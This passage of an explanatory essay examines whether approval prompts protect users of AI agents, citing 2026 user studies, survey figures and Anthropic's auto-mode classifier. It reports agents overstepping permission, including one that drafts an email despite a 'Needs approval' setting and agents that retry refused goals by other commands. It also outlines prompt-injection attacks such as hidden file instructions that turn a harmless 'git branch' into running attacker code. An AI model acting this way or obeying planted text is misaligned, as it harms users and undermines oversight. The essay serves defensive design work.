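| Refuses 5% of prompts regardless of content | 0.5 on average | 49.5 on average | 95% |
| Reads the prompts and refuses when in doubt | 8 | 42 | 95% |
| Reads the prompts and seldom refuses a harmless one | 8 | 2 | 99% |

The first user refuses 5% of commands, whether harmful or not, and so stops only 5% of the harmful ones. The second also approves 95% of commands but stops 80% of the harmful ones. The third is the best judge of the three, despite approving the most commands.

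These users differ in the gap between how often they refuse harmful commands and how often they refuse harmless ones. The gap is zero for the first user. It would also be zero for someone who refused every command, which would stop all the harmful ones but make the agent useless. A wide gap means that the user is stopping harm by judging the commands, not just by refusing a lot of them.

To measure the gap, researchers have to know which commands are harmful. An Anthropic experiment provides half of that measurement. The company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

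Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they resembled the company's ordinary users, who refuse 3% of all prompts, the gap between their refusal rates for dangerous and harmless commands was about ten percentage points. The gap seems to have nearly disappeared in long sessions. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the first user in the table.

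Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because roughly 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The testers may have cared less than they would at home, since they were working in an environment built for the study and none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. But unlike the ClickFix statistics, this experiment covers a known number of people who were each shown a harmful command, and most of them approved it.

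### Two studies with better results

People did much better in two smaller experiments, which also measured how often they refused harmless requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. During one imaginary day it proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action, which the prompt described in plain language.

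In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. They divided the volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different kind of prompt. In one scenario, the user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the file name look fine, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice data.

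| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: a short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 |
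| Yan: a plain description of each action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 53.7 |

The results of these two studies probably differ from Anthropic's 13.6% in large part because harmful requests were more frequent. They made up half of the decisions in one study and over a third in the other, so participants soon had reason to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Real users presumably see them even less often, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect.

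The requests also differed, because Yan's participants didn't have to read commands and a reasonable person might welcome some of the "harmful" actions. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as going too far, but 88% of the group asked to approve every action allowed it. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. People who can't read PowerShell evidently have views on what an assistant should do with their money and privacy, and a plain-language prompt lets them apply those views.

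### Experts who don't read the prompt

Most developers can read at least some of the commands their agents propose, but many say they don't review them carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. Inability to read commands may therefore not be the main reason people fall for ClickFix.

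In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that warnings make people careless, but it is a reason not to expect stories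 about agent incidents to make people review requests more carefully.

The survey answers are people's own accounts of their habits, and approving a command "without close review" can be reasonable when the command lists files. Still, the surveys and Anthropic's experiment suggest that agent users often fail because they don't try to judge the command, a possibility the second premise allows for.

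### When reading the prompt isn't enough

An approval prompt can also leave out the information a user needs to judge the action. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted text on web pages that caused browser agents to click the wrong button, potentially one that buys something. One of these agents, Claude in Chrome, asked for confirmation first, but it said only that it intended to click an element, without saying which one or why. Even a careful user therefore had little basis for deciding whether to approve the click.

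The coding agents in the same study did show the command and their reasons for running it, but the reasons were false. The attackers had made a stranger's comment look like the project maintainer's, and the agent presented the command as the maintainer's fix. Choi and colleagues think a user would probably approve the command, although they didn't test this on users. The victim of the fake Fortinet check was in a similar position, reasoning sensibly from text that attackers had arranged.

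A prompt can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2026 Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, described a flaw that the security company Pillar Security had found in the coding tool Cursor. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent change one of the computer's settings without asking. Cursor then asked the developer to approve "git branch", a command that normally just lists a project's branches. When the command ran, Git read the altered setting and ran the attackers' program. The attack worked even when Cursor's list of pre-approved commands was empty. A developer who read the prompt and knew what "git branch" does would have been right to approve it on the evidence they had. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

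The same problem arises without an attacker. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete old build files and build a program again. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one example project it removes only the build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and its history. Because the command is identical in both, neither a novice nor a specialist could tell from its text whether to approve it.

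Some approval prompts are harder to judge than a ClickFix command. A person facing a fake CAPTCHA can refuse as soon as they realise that the command downloads something. A developer who asked an agent to rebuild a program expects a build command, and would have to inspect the project's files to find a reason to refuse it.

The argument from ClickFix therefore reaches roughly the right conclusion from weak evidence. Approval is probably weak protection when an agent often shows people raw commands, but studies of approval itself are better evidence for that. Approval also has problems beyond those of ClickFix victims. These problems affect even people who can read commands, they get worse with repetition, and some would remain if everyone read every command in full.

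### Telling the user what will happen

A prompt that states the effect of an action gives the user the missing information. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the best-performing prompt says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It doesn't say whether this breaks the user's instructions, which appear above it, so the user still decides.

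Most of the improvement in that study came from giving people more facts. The last step, organising the same facts around the consequence, reduced harmful approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, but with 20 people in each group the true effect could be anything from a large benefit to a small harm. Decisions also took longer, with a median of 16 seconds for the short description and 33 seconds for the consequence statement. At 100 prompts a day, people would spend about 55 minutes on approvals instead of 27, and few would keep that up for every command.

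Such a statement is also only as reliable as its source. An agent that has misread a web page will describe the wrong effect by mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a separate monitor that records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's own account. In a test without human participants, it caught 89% of 120 violations. If a prompt like this gave a confident but incomplete statement for the other 11%, users might be worse off than if they saw only the command. The researchers acknowledge this risk but haven't tested it yet.

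Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system, Caper, that can describe a command's effects without having to predict them. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no internet connection, records what changes, and then either keeps the result or restores the earlier copy. On tasks where a routine-looking command started a destructive tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

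An AI model made the decisions in those tests, but a person could use the same record. Most people would understand "this deleted 214 source files" (an invented example) far better than "make clean". But a trial run can't reveal everything. A command that needs the internet may behave differently without it, and a program can be written to delay harmful actions until the trial is over.

The other useful addition is the command's source. Apple already bases its Terminal warning partly on which app the text came from. An agent's prompt could similarly show whether the user requested the command, the agent devised it, or the agent found it on a web page. If it came from a web page, the prompt could name the site, so that a user who asked for help with Zoom would see that the fix came from an unfamiliar domain.

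A provenance label would have to come from software that tracks the text, because Choi and colleagues' coding agents were wrong about where text came from. Like an address bar, the label could also be accurate and still reassure people about a malicious command. For example, a command from a shared ChatGPT conversation would be labelled "chatgpt.com", which many people would trust. None of these studies measured the effect of such a label on its own.

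### Limiting the damage

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and websites a program can reach. Like disabling the Run dialog, it protects users even if they don't understand the command. If an agent in a well-configured sandbox ran a typical ClickFix command, the infostealer could start but couldn't reach the browser passwords it was designed to steal.

Docker, which sells sandboxes, is fairly frank about what they leave exposed. In its account of the Cursor attack, the attackers' program still runs inside the sandbox. It can't copy the developer's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, but by default it may be able to use the key while the sandbox is open. The agent also works on the real project folder by default, so it can damage the project or plant something there that later runs outside the sandbox.

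Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that sandboxes had blocked tests and builds. Some tools then ask the user for permission to run the command again without the sandbox. This leaves the user judging commands again, with an incentive to approve because the task has failed. After enough of these prompts, the user may turn the sandbox off.

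Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This makes the user's decision easier because they can look at the result first. The system can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo the theft of a password.

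### Deciding in advance

Users could avoid most prompts by setting limits before the agent starts. This seems sensible, since a person can think about a rule calmly and only has to do it once. Yan tested this approach with about a third of the participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules made people less safe. Participants who set them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who approved every action one at a time. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

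Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. People may also have relaxed because they had already set some rules. Recruitment could explain part of the difference, because Yan added more people to this group after random assignment had ended. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered, so the problem was that people rarely chose them.

Developers tend to make the opposite mistake. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that many of these rules let the agent run anything through a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. Someone who writes such a rule after many interruptions isn't really limiting the agent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off.

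Limits would probably work better if the product set firm ones by default and users had to loosen them deliberately. Many practitioners already know some of the limits they would set. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights.

### Asking only about what matters

Agents could also ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences. Anthropic has moved in this direction with auto mode, which it made the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. An AI classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

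In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In an earlier test on ordinary work by Anthropic's employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The 89% and 0.4% figures come from different tests and perhaps different versions of auto mode, but together they suggest that it distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones far better than the testers did.

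Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have been doing riskier work.

Fewer prompts should help people pay attention to each one. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, against 3% of individual commands, so they are willing to say no. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would be equally alert to danger.

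The drawback is that users never see what the filter wrongly lets through, and may not even know that there is a filter. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial ones tended to offer either constant prompts or automated decisions that users could barely see or control. When the researchers set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking because it inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but a user with that setting would reasonably believe that nothing happened without their consent.

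### What is left for the user to decide

If an AI classifier catches so much more than people do, why should an agent consult people at all? According to Anthropic's numbers, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring their approval as a second check on every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have caused an enormous number of interruptions.

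That is a strong reason not to ask people about every command, but a much weaker reason never to ask them. The commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, and a classifier can detect that kind of danger from the text. Classifiers have more trouble judging what the user wanted. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It is unclear, for instance, whether "Clean up the PR" allows the agent to overwrite a project's history.

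The user knows, or can decide on the spot, whether a command's effect matches the reason for running it. This comparison is the fourth step of judging a command, and the person who set the task is often better placed to make it than any classifier. Users usually lack what the earlier steps require, but software can supply it by showing a prompt they will notice, in words they can read, that accurately describes the effect. Given plain descriptions, Yan's participants, who had no professional software background, allowed nearly all the actions they had asked for and refused most of the others.

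Human approval also matters most where a mistake can't be undone. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 40% of the incidents with a known outcome involved at least some permanent loss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

An agent could therefore reasonably run routine commands in a sandbox without asking, and ask the user before it spends money, sends data to a new recipient or permanently deletes something. The approval prompt would state the effect as recorded by software other than the agent. It should also let users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend this distinction, since an agent that takes "no" to mean "not that way" may try to reach the same result with a different command.

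None of these experiments tested that arrangement under realistic conditions, with perhaps one prompt a day and a harmful one every few months. People might read a rare prompt carefully, or they might approve it because every earlier one had been fine. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command before they had time to get tired, which is a reason not to assume that people would read carefully.
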